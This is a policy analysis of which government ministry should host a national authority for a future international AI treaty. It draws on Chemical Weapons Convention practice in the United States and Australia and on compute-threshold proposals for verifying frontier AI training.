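# Which government ministry should host the national authority for an AI treaty

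## What a treaty's national authority does, and what an AI treaty would ask of it

A national authority is the office that a state names as its contact point for a treaty. In many states it also carries out the treaty at home by collecting information from companies, passing it to the international body that checks compliance, and meeting that body's inspectors when they arrive. Almost every country has a national authority under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1997. The international body for this convention is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Its inspectors visit private chemical plants as well as government sites, because many chemicals that can go into weapons also have ordinary industrial uses.

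Politicians and researchers are now discussing a comparable treaty that would limit the development of the most advanced AI systems and use inspections to check that states comply. Each member state would need a national authority and would have to choose its host, the ministry or agency that houses the authority and whose minister answers for it. The candidates include foreign ministries, industry ministries, regulators, security agencies and technical safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced AI models. None is an obvious fit. For example, diplomats can speak to other governments but seldom know how a company trains a model. Safety institutes have engineers but usually lack the power to compel companies, and may have no right to enter a data centre.

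### The duty in Article VII(4)

The Chemical Weapons Convention imposes a small legal duty. Paragraph 4 of Article VII requires each member state to "designate or establish" a national authority as its "national focal point for effective liaison with the Organisation and other States Parties". When the convention enters into force for a state, that state must also tell the OPCW which office it has chosen. Each government decides which ministry hosts the office, how it is staffed and what powers it has.

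The explanatory note to the OPCW's *Model Decree on the Establishment of a National Authority* (2008), a template for governments drafting their own rules, distinguishes between designating an existing department as the authority and establishing a new body. It also describes two forms the authority can take. A centralised authority handles every part of the treaty at home, while a decentralised one acts as a go-between for the OPCW and the several departments that do the work.

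National authorities vary in size as much as in form. A state with no chemical weapons and hardly any industry to declare can manage with one or two people inside an existing ministry, according to the OPCW, while a state with a large chemical industry or a stockpile to destroy may need a standalone agency. Authorities for an AI treaty would probably vary in size just as much, because a handful of countries have companies that train the most advanced models, more have large data centres, and many have neither.

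Even a large authority depends on other offices. The OPCW's *National Implementation Framework*, a step-by-step guide for member states, describes the authority as a coordinator of police, customs, emergency services and industry, rather than the only body that carries out the treaty. A government that has chosen a host ministry must therefore still decide what other offices will do. In the United States, the State Department is the national authority for the chemical weapons treaty, but the Commerce Department deals with the firms.

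### Eleven functions

The 2008 model decree comes with a list of eleven functions that every member state must be able to perform, whichever office performs them. The functions fall into five groups: representing the state abroad, collecting data, compelling firms to comply, escorting inspectors and protecting secrets.

Four of the eleven tasks are international. The state has to answer the OPCW's questions about how it applies the treaty, cooperate with other member states, respond when the OPCW asks for assistance, and take part in cooperation on peaceful chemistry. Much of this is routine correspondence, but it needs someone who can commit the government, since a careless reply about a discrepancy may lead another state to suspect a violation.

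The authority gathers figures from firms on the production, processing, consumption, import and export of certain chemicals. It uses them to prepare the state's declarations, which are reports on sites and activities that the state must send to the inspectorate, and submits these on time. In Malaysia, companies above a set threshold report to the national authority, the NACWC, each year on what they did in the previous calendar year. Those that deal in chemicals on the convention's three control lists, known as schedules, also report what they expect to do in the coming year.

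The OPCW recommends that, besides adding up the returns, authorities look for discrepancies before they submit anything, check company figures against other sources, and make plants keep the records behind their declarations. The treaty does not require these extra steps, so a state can meet its duties by forwarding what firms send, in which case the quality of its declarations depends on the firms.

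Licensing chemical facilities, controlling imports and exports of scheduled chemicals, and monitoring and enforcing compliance all need legal force. The model decree lets the authority's staff require any person or company to hand over information relevant to the convention, and an optional clause lets them appoint national inspectors to visit plants. In Malaysia, a company that fails to submit its annual declaration commits a criminal offence under a 2005 Act. The OPCW notes that some states let the national authority run the licensing system, while others use their existing licensing and customs systems and have the responsible ministry consult the authority. The OPCW's lawyers suggest that other states consider Singapore's provision, which lets officials demand details of scheduled chemicals in transit from shippers and ships' masters, and stop a ship from leaving port until its master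 complies. A treaty that tracked AI chips would raise a similar problem with goods in transit, because chips also cross several jurisdictions between factory and buyer.

Only one of the eleven functions concerns inspections directly, but it puts the office under the most time pressure. Most visits are routine inspections, which check a declaration and imply no suspicion. Another state can request a challenge inspection when it alleges a violation. Government officials escort the international inspectors on site during both kinds of visit. A team usually has two or three inspectors. The NACWC receives at least 24 hours' notice of a visit to a plant that makes Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly controlled group. The minimum is 48 hours for Schedule 2, 120 hours for Schedule 3, and two weeks for other chemical plants. An office that closes for a long weekend could miss the whole notice period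 for a Schedule 1 plant. For Schedule 1 plants, the state must also conclude a facility agreement with the OPCW that sets site-specific rules for inspections, so some of the work comes long before any visit.

The remaining function is to protect classified information. The model decree extends this protection to all data the authority receives under the national implementing law, including much commercial information. Inspections can expose such information, so inspection treaties provide for managed access, which lets inspectors check compliance without seeing unrelated secrets. Someone on the national side has to know which pipes, labels or files are unrelated to compliance, and has to persuade the inspectors on the spot.

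### Where states have put the office

Most of these functions are administrative, legal or technical, but foreign ministries lead more national authorities than any other kind of ministry. In 2008 the OPCW reported that most member states had set up an inter-ministerial body, most often chaired by the foreign ministry, in some cases by the defence or industry ministry, and in a few by the president's office, the health ministry or the environment ministry. The model decree follows the common pattern, with a board of ministries above a small secretariat, and suggests board seats for a university, the chamber of commerce and the chemical industry's association.

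The table gives more recent hosts for eleven states. Ten of the entries come from the OPCW's *List of Participants of the Thirtieth Session* (2025), which records the delegates at the member states' conference of 24–28 November 2025. These are the states, alphabetically from Afghanistan to the United Kingdom, where a delegate's title links the national authority, or the office that implements the convention, to a particular ministry or government office. Malaysia's entry comes from its national authority's website.

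| State | Ministry or office | Post or body that shows the link |
|---|---|---|
| Algeria | National defence | Executive secretary of the inter-ministerial committee |
| Bahamas | Foreign affairs | Chief coordinator of the national authority |
| Brazil | Science, technology and innovation | Executive secretary of the national authority |
| Cameroon | External relations | Head of the national authority |
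| Canada | Global Affairs Canada (foreign ministry) | National coordinator of the national authority |
| China | Industry and information technology | Convention implementation office |
| Cuba | Office of Environmental Regulation and Safety | Deputy head, listed under the national authority |
| France | Armed forces | Convention implementation office only |
| Malaysia | Foreign affairs | The national authority itself |
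| Philippines | Office of the Executive Secretary | Director in the national authority |
| Saudi Arabia | Foreign affairs | General supervisor of the authority's secretariat |

Five of the eleven are foreign ministries, which fits the 2008 description, but the sample is too rough for percentages. A conference in The Hague attracts diplomats, and India, Iran and Libya sent national authority officials whose titles mention no ministry. China and Russia are more informative than the count. China has a large chemical industry and keeps its implementation office in the industry ministry, but a diplomat from the foreign ministry's arms control department headed its delegation. Russia's representative was a deputy minister of industry and trade, so diplomats do not always speak for their governments at the OPCW.

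Some of the technical knowledge at the conference also came from outside ministries. Finland brought the director of its institute for verifying the convention, and South Korea brought two staff members from the treaties division of its chemical industry association. A host ministry that lacks specialists can borrow them from organizations like these. Most governments might not accept the Korean arrangement for AI, however, because it puts employees of the inspected industry's own association on the national delegation.

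### AI agreements in December 2026

AI has no equivalent of the OPCW, and governments are still asking for one. On 21 September 2026 the office of Finland's president published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a statement by leaders and ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. "Frontier" models are the most capable ones. The signatories want mandatory testing before companies release a model, and want governments to share reports of serious safety incidents. They also ask the members of the United Nations to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds.

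A day later the list had grown to 21 countries, according to the journalist Stanciuc (2026) in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India were not on it, although the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, had said the same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during his country's G20 presidency. By mid-October more than 30 countries had signed, according to Komaitis (2026) in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*. Komaitis supports the testing but doubts the new institution. He would rather build up technical capacity in many places and connect it through common standards, as the bodies that run the internet do. Under his plan there might be no single inspectorate, and the competence of national bodies would matter even more.

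France, Japan and the United Kingdom did sign a later text, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). Nine heads of state and government and nine companies, among them Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, agreed on it on 9 November. Neither the United States nor China signed. The signatories promise strict compliance with safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise, under the oversight of those authorities. The phrase resembles the language of the chemical treaty, but a competent authority in the Paris text supervises companies, and nothing in the text makes it a contact point for an inspectorate. The French group CeSIA said the declaration lacks teeth, as Stanciuc reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). The criticism is fair on inspections, because the text commits developers to support independent evaluation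 only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

The closest binding instrument is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which states began signing in September 2024. It protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law in the use of AI. Each party must set up or name at least one domestic oversight mechanism with enough independence, power and expertise to do its job, and must report periodically to a conference of the parties. It does not provide for international inspections. A government could meet the convention's requirements with a human rights commission or a data protection office, neither of which would be ready to receive foreign inspectors at a data centre.

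### The tasks in the proposals

The most detailed source on the work that inspections would bring is a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if companies build it with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards such systems. Its central limit is on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal, training between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring by "coalition authorities", and training below 10²² would need no permission. The upper limit is low enough to rule out training a model like China's DeepSeek-R1, which Scher and colleagues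 estimate took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

Declaring computing sites would be the first large task. The draft bans any concentration of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. A rule at that level would affect universities and medium-sized firms as well as the big AI companies. The national authority would need a register of such sites. Scher and colleagues expect some owners to refuse to come forward, so they propose that intelligence and law-enforcement agencies find undeclared chips using mandatory reporting, supply-chain records, electricity consumption, whistleblowers and challenge inspections.

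The authority would have to estimate the operations in a training run, which are roughly the number of chips times the operations each performs per second times the running time. An H100 at about half its top low-precision speed performs around 10¹⁵ operations a second. Sixteen of them would reach the monitored threshold of 10²² in about a week and the banned level of 10²⁴ in about two years. A data centre with 10,000 of them would reach 10²⁴ in about 28 hours. Annual declarations like the chemical treaty's would be far too slow for such a site, and a prohibited run could be nearly over within the 24 hours' notice that Malaysia gets for a Schedule 1 plant. Inspectors might still find traces afterwards, but the authority would need current information from the site.

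The thresholds might also have to fall over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of capability fall by a factor of three each year. They argue that if research continued at that pace, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring would have to fall at the same rate. A threshold of sixteen chips would drop to about five after one year and about two after two years. This is one of their reasons for restricting research as well as hardware. The national authority's register could therefore grow every year, whereas member states of the chemical treaty did not amend its schedules until 2019.

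Admitting inspectors would also be different. Chemical inspectors leave when they finish checking, but under the draft, AI inspectors would at first have ongoing physical access to the chips, because remote methods of checking are immature. Escorting them would become a standing job at every large site. The inspectors would verify that medium-scale training uses only approved methods, which presumably means looking at training code. They would find it hard to check whether a company's valuable techniques are legal without exposing them. States would also verify the research restrictions partly by interviewing researchers, and the authority might have to arrange those interviews.

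Governments already agree more on arranging model tests than on any other task. The September statement calls for testing before release by qualified evaluators with "sufficient access to assess risks". An office in each state would have to decide who is qualified, obtain the access and pass on the results. That office, or another, would send incident reports to other governments and notify them when a model crosses a capability threshold. The signatories in Paris added rapid alert systems and confidential channels for whistleblowers to the list.

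Other proposals give less detail about national work. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) call for governments to turn broad aims into concrete claims that others can check, and discuss verification through oversight, proofs and infrastructure. Such a claim would be the AI counterpart of a chemical declaration, and a particular office would have to make it and take responsibility for it. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that governments can constrain the development and release of frontier models in ways that others can verify, report and independently audit. This would also require someone at the national level to receive the reports.

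Neither intergovernmental text names a host. The September statement doesn't mention a national authority, and the Paris text lets each country choose its "competent national authorities". Scher and colleagues do assign one task, finding chips, to intelligence and police agencies. Another candidate is the AI safety institute. The Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out* describes a "conditional" treaty under which AI development would pause once these institutes determined that its risks had become unacceptable. That would give a technical institute a decision with enormous commercial and diplomatic consequences. Even if the institute is right about the risk, it may lack the standing to stop a company or to explain the pause to another government.

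### Two states or many

The right host ministry may depend on who does the inspecting. Scher and colleagues propose an Executive Council that starts with two members, the United States and China, and they give special weight to each country's independent efforts to check the other. A different draft, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same three organs as the OPCW. Article III of that draft sets up a conference that meets at least once a year and gives every member one vote, a 15-seat Executive Council with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and a Technical Secretariat.

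When a treaty has a standing international secretariat, the inspectors are international civil servants, and a ministry that knows the industry can receive them without much difficulty. Under a treaty between two rivals, the inspectors each country receives are officials of the other's government. The host government has to watch them for espionage while helping them do their work, and it also has to send inspectors of its own.

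After the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to destroy their intermediate-range missiles, the American government created an On-Site Inspection Agency inside the Defense Department. Its staff inspected Soviet missile sites and escorted Soviet inspectors at American ones. This precedent gives some support to choosing a defence or security ministry as host for an AI agreement between the United States and China. But the 1987 treaty dealt mainly with military sites and their contractors, while private companies own most of the computing power that an AI treaty would cover. Those companies have customers in many countries and may resist opening their sites to a military agency.

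The OPCW's arrangement suits a treaty with many members, most of which have little to inspect. A country with no large data centres can host the office in its foreign ministry with almost no disadvantage. If the United States and China made an agreement first and other states joined later, as Scher and colleagues hope, those two might keep one kind of host while most new members chose another.

### Four tests for a host

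Four tests follow from these tasks, and each comes down to a question about an ordinary working day.

Expertise is the ability of the host's staff to judge what a company declares and what an inspector asks to see. Suppose a company declares a training run of 9 × 10²³ operations, just below the ban in the draft by Scher and colleagues. Someone in the host's own office should be able to tell from the chip count, the running time and the electricity bill whether the figure is plausible. Otherwise, the state will forward the company's number under its own name. Komaitis worries about governments depending on companies in this way for the evidence they need to regulate them. A host can borrow experts, as Finland and South Korea do for chemistry, but its own staff must know enough to recognize when they need help.

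The second test is whether the host has the legal power to compel information, enter premises and punish refusal. If the owner of a data centre refuses to admit international inspectors, the host should be able to get them in before the treaty's deadline. A ministry that has to ask another department to seek a warrant might manage this, provided the two have rehearsed. A promise of voluntary cooperation is weaker because it tends to fail in the cases that matter most.

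Companies will judge a host differently, by whether they can show it secrets without fearing leaks or unrelated enforcement. A developer may hesitate to let the host's staff read its training code if others in the government might see it. Strong legal powers can make companies less trusting. A regulator that fines companies for breaches of consumer or competition law may have trouble convincing them that it won't use what it learns as an escort in its other cases, and companies may suspect that a security agency wants the code for itself. A law can help, for example by barring the use of information from treaty work for any other purpose, but companies have to believe that officials will obey it.

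Diplomatic accountability is the ability to speak for the state abroad and be held to what one says. If another government accuses the state of leaving a large computing site out of its declaration, the host's minister needs to be able to answer in the state's name, admit any mistake, and get it corrected at home. A foreign minister can easily answer for the state but may struggle to get the mistake corrected. The director of a technical institute may know precisely what went wrong at the site but has no authority to admit it to another government.

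## United States, chemical treaty: the State Department as authority, the Commerce Department for firms

The United States made its foreign ministry responsible for the Chemical Weapons Convention but gave most of the powers over companies to other departments. The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 requires the president to designate the State Department as the national authority and makes the Secretary of State its director. President Bill Clinton divided the rest of the work among departments in Executive Order 13128 of 25 June 1999. Both texts, which appear in the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, show how a foreign ministry can serve as the national authority by relying on other departments for the powers it lacks.

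### Who does what

The State Department must authorise any international inspection on American soil. When the OPCW announces a routine inspection, the department must notify the plant's owner and operator in writing within six hours, or as soon as possible after that. It must also ensure that each plant handling Schedule 2 chemicals has a facility agreement, unless the plant and the OPCW agree that it doesn't need one. Under the U.S. Code, the owner can help prepare for the negotiations over the agreement and, where practicable, observe them.

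Commerce deals with the firms through its Bureau of Industry and Security, called the Bureau of Export Administration until 2002. Commerce writes the regulations on records and declarations, but State sets the deadline and must approve the text before Commerce issues it. Commerce also obtains and executes search warrants for the plants it regulates, restricts chemical imports, and can suspend a company's export privileges.

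The Defense and Energy departments are responsible for their own sites. An interagency group coordinates the arrangement. Its members are the secretaries of defense, commerce and energy, the attorney general, and any other agency heads the president adds.

| Task | Who does it | Source of the power |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking to the OPCW and other member states | State | 1998 act |
| Authorising inspections and notifying owners | State | 1998 act |
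| Writing the rules for firms | Commerce, with State's approval | Executive order |
| Obtaining warrants for commercial plants | Commerce | Executive order |
| Imposing civil penalties | State, with Commerce handling part of the proceedings | Both |
| Investigating suspected chemical weapons crimes | FBI | Executive order |
| Deciding whether the national interest justifies releasing a firm's confidential data | State, with the interagency group | Executive order |

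The division of responsibility gets complicated when a plant refuses entry. Under the text the Senate passed in May 1997, printed in the Congressional Record as the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1997* (1997), the government first asks for the owner's consent, which the owner may withhold "for any reason or no reason". If the owner refuses a routine inspection, the government asks a federal judge for an administrative warrant, with a sworn statement that the treaty covers the site and that the OPCW selected it properly. Refusing consent is lawful, but wilfully blocking an inspection that the act authorises can cost a company up to $25,000 a day. The Secretary of State gives notice of the penalty, an administrative law judge hears the case if the company requests it, and the State Department can change or cancel the judge's decision within 30 days.

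Setting this up took 32 months. The convention bound the United States from 29 April 1997, and its first declaration was due 30 days later. A 1992 study for the Defense Nuclear Agency had found that each agency could make companies report only for its own mandate, so existing law could not be used to collect the industrial data. Congress passed the act in October 1998, and Clinton's order followed eight months later. In July 1999 Commerce and State proposed rules side by side in the Federal Register's *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations* (1999), with State's half covering samples and enforcement. Commerce published its regulations in the Federal Register (1999) on 30 December. Until then State could represent the country in The Hague, but the government had no rules in force requiring chemical companies to make declarations.

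Congress caused more than half of that delay, and a different host would also have had to wait for the act. The executive order, the drafting and the approvals took the other 14 months. A department might have finished sooner if the act had given it its own rule-making power.

### The plan for an arms control agency

In the mid-1990s, the government originally planned to put the national authority's office in the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, a small body outside the State Department that worked on arms treaties. The agency asked for $10 million for the office in its 1995 budget, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee (1994). Commerce, which would have to collect the declarations from industry, estimated its first-year costs at about $3 million but had no money for the job in that year's budget.

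Officials explained the plan to companies at six regional seminars in the spring of 1995. *CWC Industry Outreach III* (Burck and Snyder, 1995) contains the scripts. Under the plan, an existing interagency group would set policy, the new office would handle daily administration, and Commerce and Defense would deal with commercial and military sites. The project officer, Rick D'Andrea, told the audience that the government had chosen this design "rather than create yet another bureaucracy".

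By April 1997 the administration had stopped insisting on a particular host. Its bill, the U.S. Senate's *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1997* (1997), required the president to establish an authority without naming a host. The bill gave Commerce the power to write the reporting rules, and for other inspections it let the president pick a "lead agency" based on that agency's relationship with the site. The Senate Judiciary Committee rewrote the bill and named State as the authority. The arms control agency merged into State in April 1999, and State's new Bureau of Arms Control issued the department's half of the proposed rules that July.

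The State Department took on the chemical treaty just as it absorbed an agency that had spent years preparing for it. No agency with comparable experience of inspecting data centres exists for a foreign ministry to absorb today, so a ministry that hosted an AI authority would have to recruit specialists or depend on other departments for them.

### An FBI agent on every visit, and no environmental or safety regulators

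The act has an unusual rule about who escorts inspectors (22 U.S.C. 6723). The State Department coordinates the selection of federal employees who accompany them and must keep the number to the minimum necessary. A special agent of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) must join every visit, while employees of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) are barred from taking part.

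Congress soon had to fund the FBI rule and make an exception to it. In November 1999 it told State to repay the bureau's escort costs on request for two years, up to a total of $2 million. It also asked the FBI to report on how it would pay for the work afterwards. Commerce had predicted about 40 inspections of commercial plants a year. At that rate the cap would cover at most $25,000 a visit, and less once it also covered the FBI's trips to military sites. In October 2000 Congress exempted the plants that destroy chemical weapons. International inspectors stay at these plants while destruction is under way, so the rule would have kept FBI agents there for years.

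An AI treaty could run into the same difficulty immediately, because the continuous access that Scher and colleagues propose would require posting an agent permanently at every large computing site. Congress took less than two years to drop the requirement for an agent at the most similar chemical sites. Since 2001, contractors have also been able to act as escorts at government facilities if a federal employee leads them, which lets people who know the plant take part.

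The origin of the ban on EPA and OSHA staff is less clear. In 1994 the Senate Intelligence Committee asked whether it was proper to force a private site to admit inspectors under the treaty and then have the escorts report unrelated offences, such as breaches of EPA or OSHA rules. The committee was partly concerned that if the United States requested a challenge inspection abroad, the other country might retaliate by demanding one at an American company. The US government would then have diplomatic reasons to cooperate even if the demand was baseless. The committee thought that a bar on using what escorts saw for unrelated law enforcement might have won more cooperation from industry.

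The Clinton administration disagreed, replying that escorts "will not be barred from reporting what they see" and that the government could justifiably prosecute. It added that the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main trade body for large producers, had seen the first draft of the legislation and not objected. Representatives of two trade associations told the committee that their members were used to inspections whose results reached other agencies.

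The administration's bill of April 1997 contained neither the FBI rule nor the ban. The Judiciary Committee's version contained both, and the Senate passed it by voice vote on 23 May, five weeks after the original bill arrived. None of the senators who spoke that day explained the ban. The 1994 worry is the most likely reason for it, but that is an inference. The House and Senate never held a conference on the bill, where the question might have come up. In 1998 Congress put the Senate text, unamended, into a large spending law, according to *Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bowman, 2002), a briefing for Congress.

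The ban protects companies less than it seems to. It controls who enters the plant, but the Senate text also requires the government to share information with other federal agencies "for enforcement of this Act or any other law". An FBI agent who noticed illegal dumping could still tell the EPA. Another clause gives companies some protection by excluding from inspections the records a firm keeps for environmental or safety regulators, unless the convention requires access.

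Congress reused the ban in 2006, when it passed a law to carry out the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency wider access to nuclear-related sites. The U.S. Code bars EPA and OSHA employees from taking part in that access at private locations, and this time the ban also covers the mine safety regulator. The same section has no rule about the FBI.

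The equivalent rule for AI would keep competition, consumer protection and privacy officials out of data centres during treaty inspections. A developer might welcome that, but it would probably care more about what happens to its information afterwards. Limiting how other agencies use that information, perhaps with an exception for serious crimes, would help more than keeping their officials out of inspections.

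### What the chemical industry wanted

Large chemical companies supported the convention but had many worries. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study for Congress, identified the loss of trade secrets during inspections as the main one. Some inspectors would come from countries whose firms competed with American ones. The study judged that inspections might only slightly increase the risk of industrial espionage, since spies had many other methods. Companies also wanted a firm exemption from freedom of information requests and a simple way to claim compensation if they lost a secret through an inspection.

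Chemical companies also had a commercial reason to accept inspections, because the convention restricts chemical trade with countries that stay outside it. In 1996 the heads of 53 chemical companies warned that failure to ratify might jeopardise the industry's standing as a preferred supplier. During the ratification debate, a senator cited an estimate of $600 million a year in lost exports (Congressional Record, 1997). An AI treaty might offer developers no such benefit, but if members agreed to sell advanced chips or AI services only to one another, companies would have a similar reason to want their government to join.

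Not all of industry agreed. In the Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), Senator Jesse Helms, who opposed the treaty, pointed out that the manufacturers' association had only 191 member companies. He said the treaty would affect at least 3,000 businesses, many of which had never heard of it. He had a point about awareness, since three years earlier the Intelligence Committee had called the industry's response to government seminars "modest at best". A trade representative had also said that the treaty would affect members of another 60 to 80 trade associations, in fields from paint to food processing.

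Companies got much of what they asked for. The act exempts confidential business information from freedom of information requests, though Senator Patrick Leahy and his colleagues removed the administration's broader exemption for all information agencies collected under the treaty. Companies also got better terms on compensation than the administration had wanted. In 1994 the executive branch had declined to accept any liability, partly because a company could hardly ever prove that an inspector had leaked its secrets. Under the 1997 text, which Leahy feared would be "a surer bet than the lottery", a company only has to make out an initial case, and the government must then disprove it.

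The compensation procedure also gives State a job that suits it. A company must notify the national authority a year before suing the government over a lost trade secret, and State must spend that year seeking redress through diplomacy. If an AI inspector passed a developer's training methods to a competitor abroad, a foreign ministry would be the natural office to take up the complaint with the inspector's government.

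### Commerce's promises in 1997

Companies dealt mostly with the Commerce Department, which tried to reassure them. In 1997 the head of its export bureau told a congressional committee that the department expected about 2,000 plant sites to have to file declarations. More than 90 per cent would need only a simple form giving the site's location and general range of production. About 140 firms would have to complete longer forms about chemicals on the treaty's schedules, and about 40 commercial sites a year would receive a routine inspection.

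Senator Joseph Biden gave a breakdown at the April hearing that fits these totals. He expected 11 facilities to fall under the rules for Schedule 1, fewer than 35 under Schedule 2, about 100 under Schedule 3, and up to 1,800 companies under the rules for other organic chemicals. The Senate text allows at most 20 routine inspections a year for the last two groups combined when the government needs a warrant. If that limit applied to all routine inspections, inspectors would visit a typical site in those groups about once a century.

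These figures are forecasts made before the government could require industrial declarations, so they show the workload Commerce prepared for rather than its actual workload since. In 1994 the executive branch had expected some 6,000 facilities in the Schedule 3 and other organic groups alone, about three times the later total. A government planning an AI authority should expect its forecasts to be wrong by a similar margin, because nobody has a full list of computing sites and any change in the threshold would change how many are covered.

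In the testimony, Commerce also promised not to permit "fishing expeditions". It said it would help firms decide what counted as confidential, work with them on draft facility agreements before any inspectors came, and protect them from unwarranted requests. It would also take the lead on managed access in a challenge inspection of an ordinary commercial plant. Two years earlier, one of its officials had told the seminars that Commerce would "serve as industry's advocate". The department still describes its role in similar terms. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *About the CWC* lists its objectives as demonstrating American compliance, protecting business information as far as possible and keeping companies' costs down.

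By 1995, Commerce's treaty compliance division had eight professionals. They included a chemical engineer with long experience in industry and the army's Chemical Corps, and a chemist with a doctorate who had been the State Department's technical expert at the treaty negotiations.

### A foreign ministry as host for an AI authority

The strongest argument for a foreign ministry is that it already has an embassy in every important capital and a minister who can commit the government. The American arrangement also gives the State Department some control at home. The department authorises each inspection and approves the Commerce Department's rules, so other countries can hold the Secretary of State to account for both. This gives it a much stronger claim to speak for the country than it would have if it only forwarded letters.

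The State Department did not choose the limits on its accountability. The Judiciary Committee's bill lets the president refuse any inspection that "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States", a power the administration had not asked for. Biden told the Senate that refusing a properly authorised inspection would, with few exceptions, violate the convention, and predicted that China would use the precedent. *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban*, in Issues in Science and Technology, also accused Congress of trying to weaken verification. A similar clause in an AI law would do more damage, because a president could plausibly call almost any leading developer's data centre a matter of national security. The Secretary of State would then have to defend refusing inspections at the sites that other countries most wanted to see.

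If the owner of a site refuses a challenge inspection, the American government needs a criminal search warrant, and must show a judge probable cause to believe that a violation has occurred. Suppose China alleged that a warehouse in Texas held an undeclared cluster of AI chips, based on intelligence it would not share in full. State might want to let the inspectors in to prove the allegation false, but the judge might find the evidence too weak. Any host in the United States would face this constitutional problem, but it would be hardest on a foreign ministry, because that ministry would have promised the other side access.

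The ministry would need domestic inspection powers that work much faster than those in the chemical weapons law. At a data centre with 10,000 H100 chips, a banned training run could take little more than a day, so the owner could lawfully refuse consent and finish the run while officials in two departments prepared the warrant application. If the owner then defied the warrant, the penalty of $25,000 a day would be small compared with the value of the chips, about $300 million, although the threat of up to a year in prison for knowing violations might deter executives. The nuclear law of 2006 is a better model for speed, because it lets officials enter without consent or a warrant, as far as the Constitution permits, when the Additional Protocol requires access at two hours' notice or less.

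State's power to approve Commerce's regulations is useful only if someone at State can spot a bad one. For example, a draft rule might count the operations in each data centre separately. A company could then split a banned run between two sites and declare 6 × 10²³ operations at each, so that both declarations fell below the limit of 10²⁴ even though the total was 1.2 × 10²⁴. A diplomat without technical help might well approve such a rule. The government's AI testing centre could lend people for these reviews, but State would still need a few engineers of its own.

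It is unclear whether a department that defends firms can also police them, but the two jobs fit together in some ways. Companies are more likely to make honest declarations and admit inspectors if the office they deal with helps them protect their secrets, and most inspections of chemical plants need cooperation rather than force. Commerce also shares the policing with other bodies. OPCW inspectors check the declarations, the FBI investigates possible crimes, and State imposes the penalties. France also divides these tasks among ministries.

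But a department that represents companies has little reason to look for mistakes in their figures. Commerce collects and checks the declarations, argues for the company when inspectors ask for more, and decides when to seek a warrant. If it were too lenient, State might not find out until another government complained. The risk would be greater for AI, because only a few companies train the most advanced models, and they have far more influence in Washington than a typical chemical plant owner. Commerce also has an interest in selling their products abroad, and the same bureau decides on export licences for advanced chips. Companies may depend on its goodwill, but it would be under pressure to favour them.

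A foreign ministry could still be a workable host if it relied on two other departments instead of one. Commerce, or its equivalent elsewhere, could collect declarations and help companies prepare for inspections and protect their secrets during them. Another office, perhaps in the justice ministry, would audit the figures, apply for warrants, and report to the foreign minister when a company's account looked wrong. Without that office, the foreign minister would answer to other governments for declarations checked only by the department that advocates for the industry. The extra office would add another handover to an already slow arrangement, so the law would have to set deadlines in hours for each step.

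## Australia: a statutory regulator under the foreign minister

Australia also made its foreign minister responsible for the Chemical Weapons Convention, but it gave the powers over companies to the same office that deals with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office (ASNO) issues permits to chemical firms, inspects them, compiles the national declaration and escorts OPCW inspectors. It does comparable work for nuclear material and the treaty banning nuclear tests. Its staff belong to the Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade (DFAT), while its head has statutory powers.

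### One director under three acts

Each treaty has its own act and statutory post. The Director General holds all three posts and reports directly to the foreign minister. The oldest post is Director of Safeguards, under a 1987 act. Safeguards are the checks the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to confirm that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The other two posts cover chemical weapons, under a 1994 act, and the nuclear test ban, under a 1998 act.

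ASNO grew out of a safeguards office that opened in 1974 inside the Australian Atomic Energy Commission. The office moved from Sydney to Canberra in 1990, to be closer to national policymaking, and joined the foreign ministry in 1994. When Parliament created the chemical post, the government gave it to the Director of Safeguards, and did the same with the test ban post. The foreign ministry therefore took in a working technical office rather than building one. The State Department gained specialists in a similar way when it absorbed the arms control agency, but most of the powers over American firms stayed with Commerce.

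The 1994 act (Federal Register of Legislation, 1994) gives ASNO's director a permit system backed by offences, which an ordinary foreign-ministry desk does not have. It is an offence to make scheduled chemicals outside the terms of a permit, breach a permit's conditions, interfere with monitoring equipment or make false statements. Helping to develop, produce or use chemical weapons carries a penalty of life imprisonment. Courts can hear some cases in private, which may matter to a company with trade secrets. The offence of interfering with monitoring equipment would suit an AI treaty particularly well if inspectors installed sensors in data centres.

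ASNO has also used its powers for small matters. According to *Output 1.5*, a chapter of an earlier ASNO annual report, the office inspected a chemical plant in Melbourne under section 35 of the act when the plant kept sending its reports late. The plant has reported on time since. A ministry without inspectors could only have sent another reminder or asked a different department to act.

### From company reports to an OPCW visit

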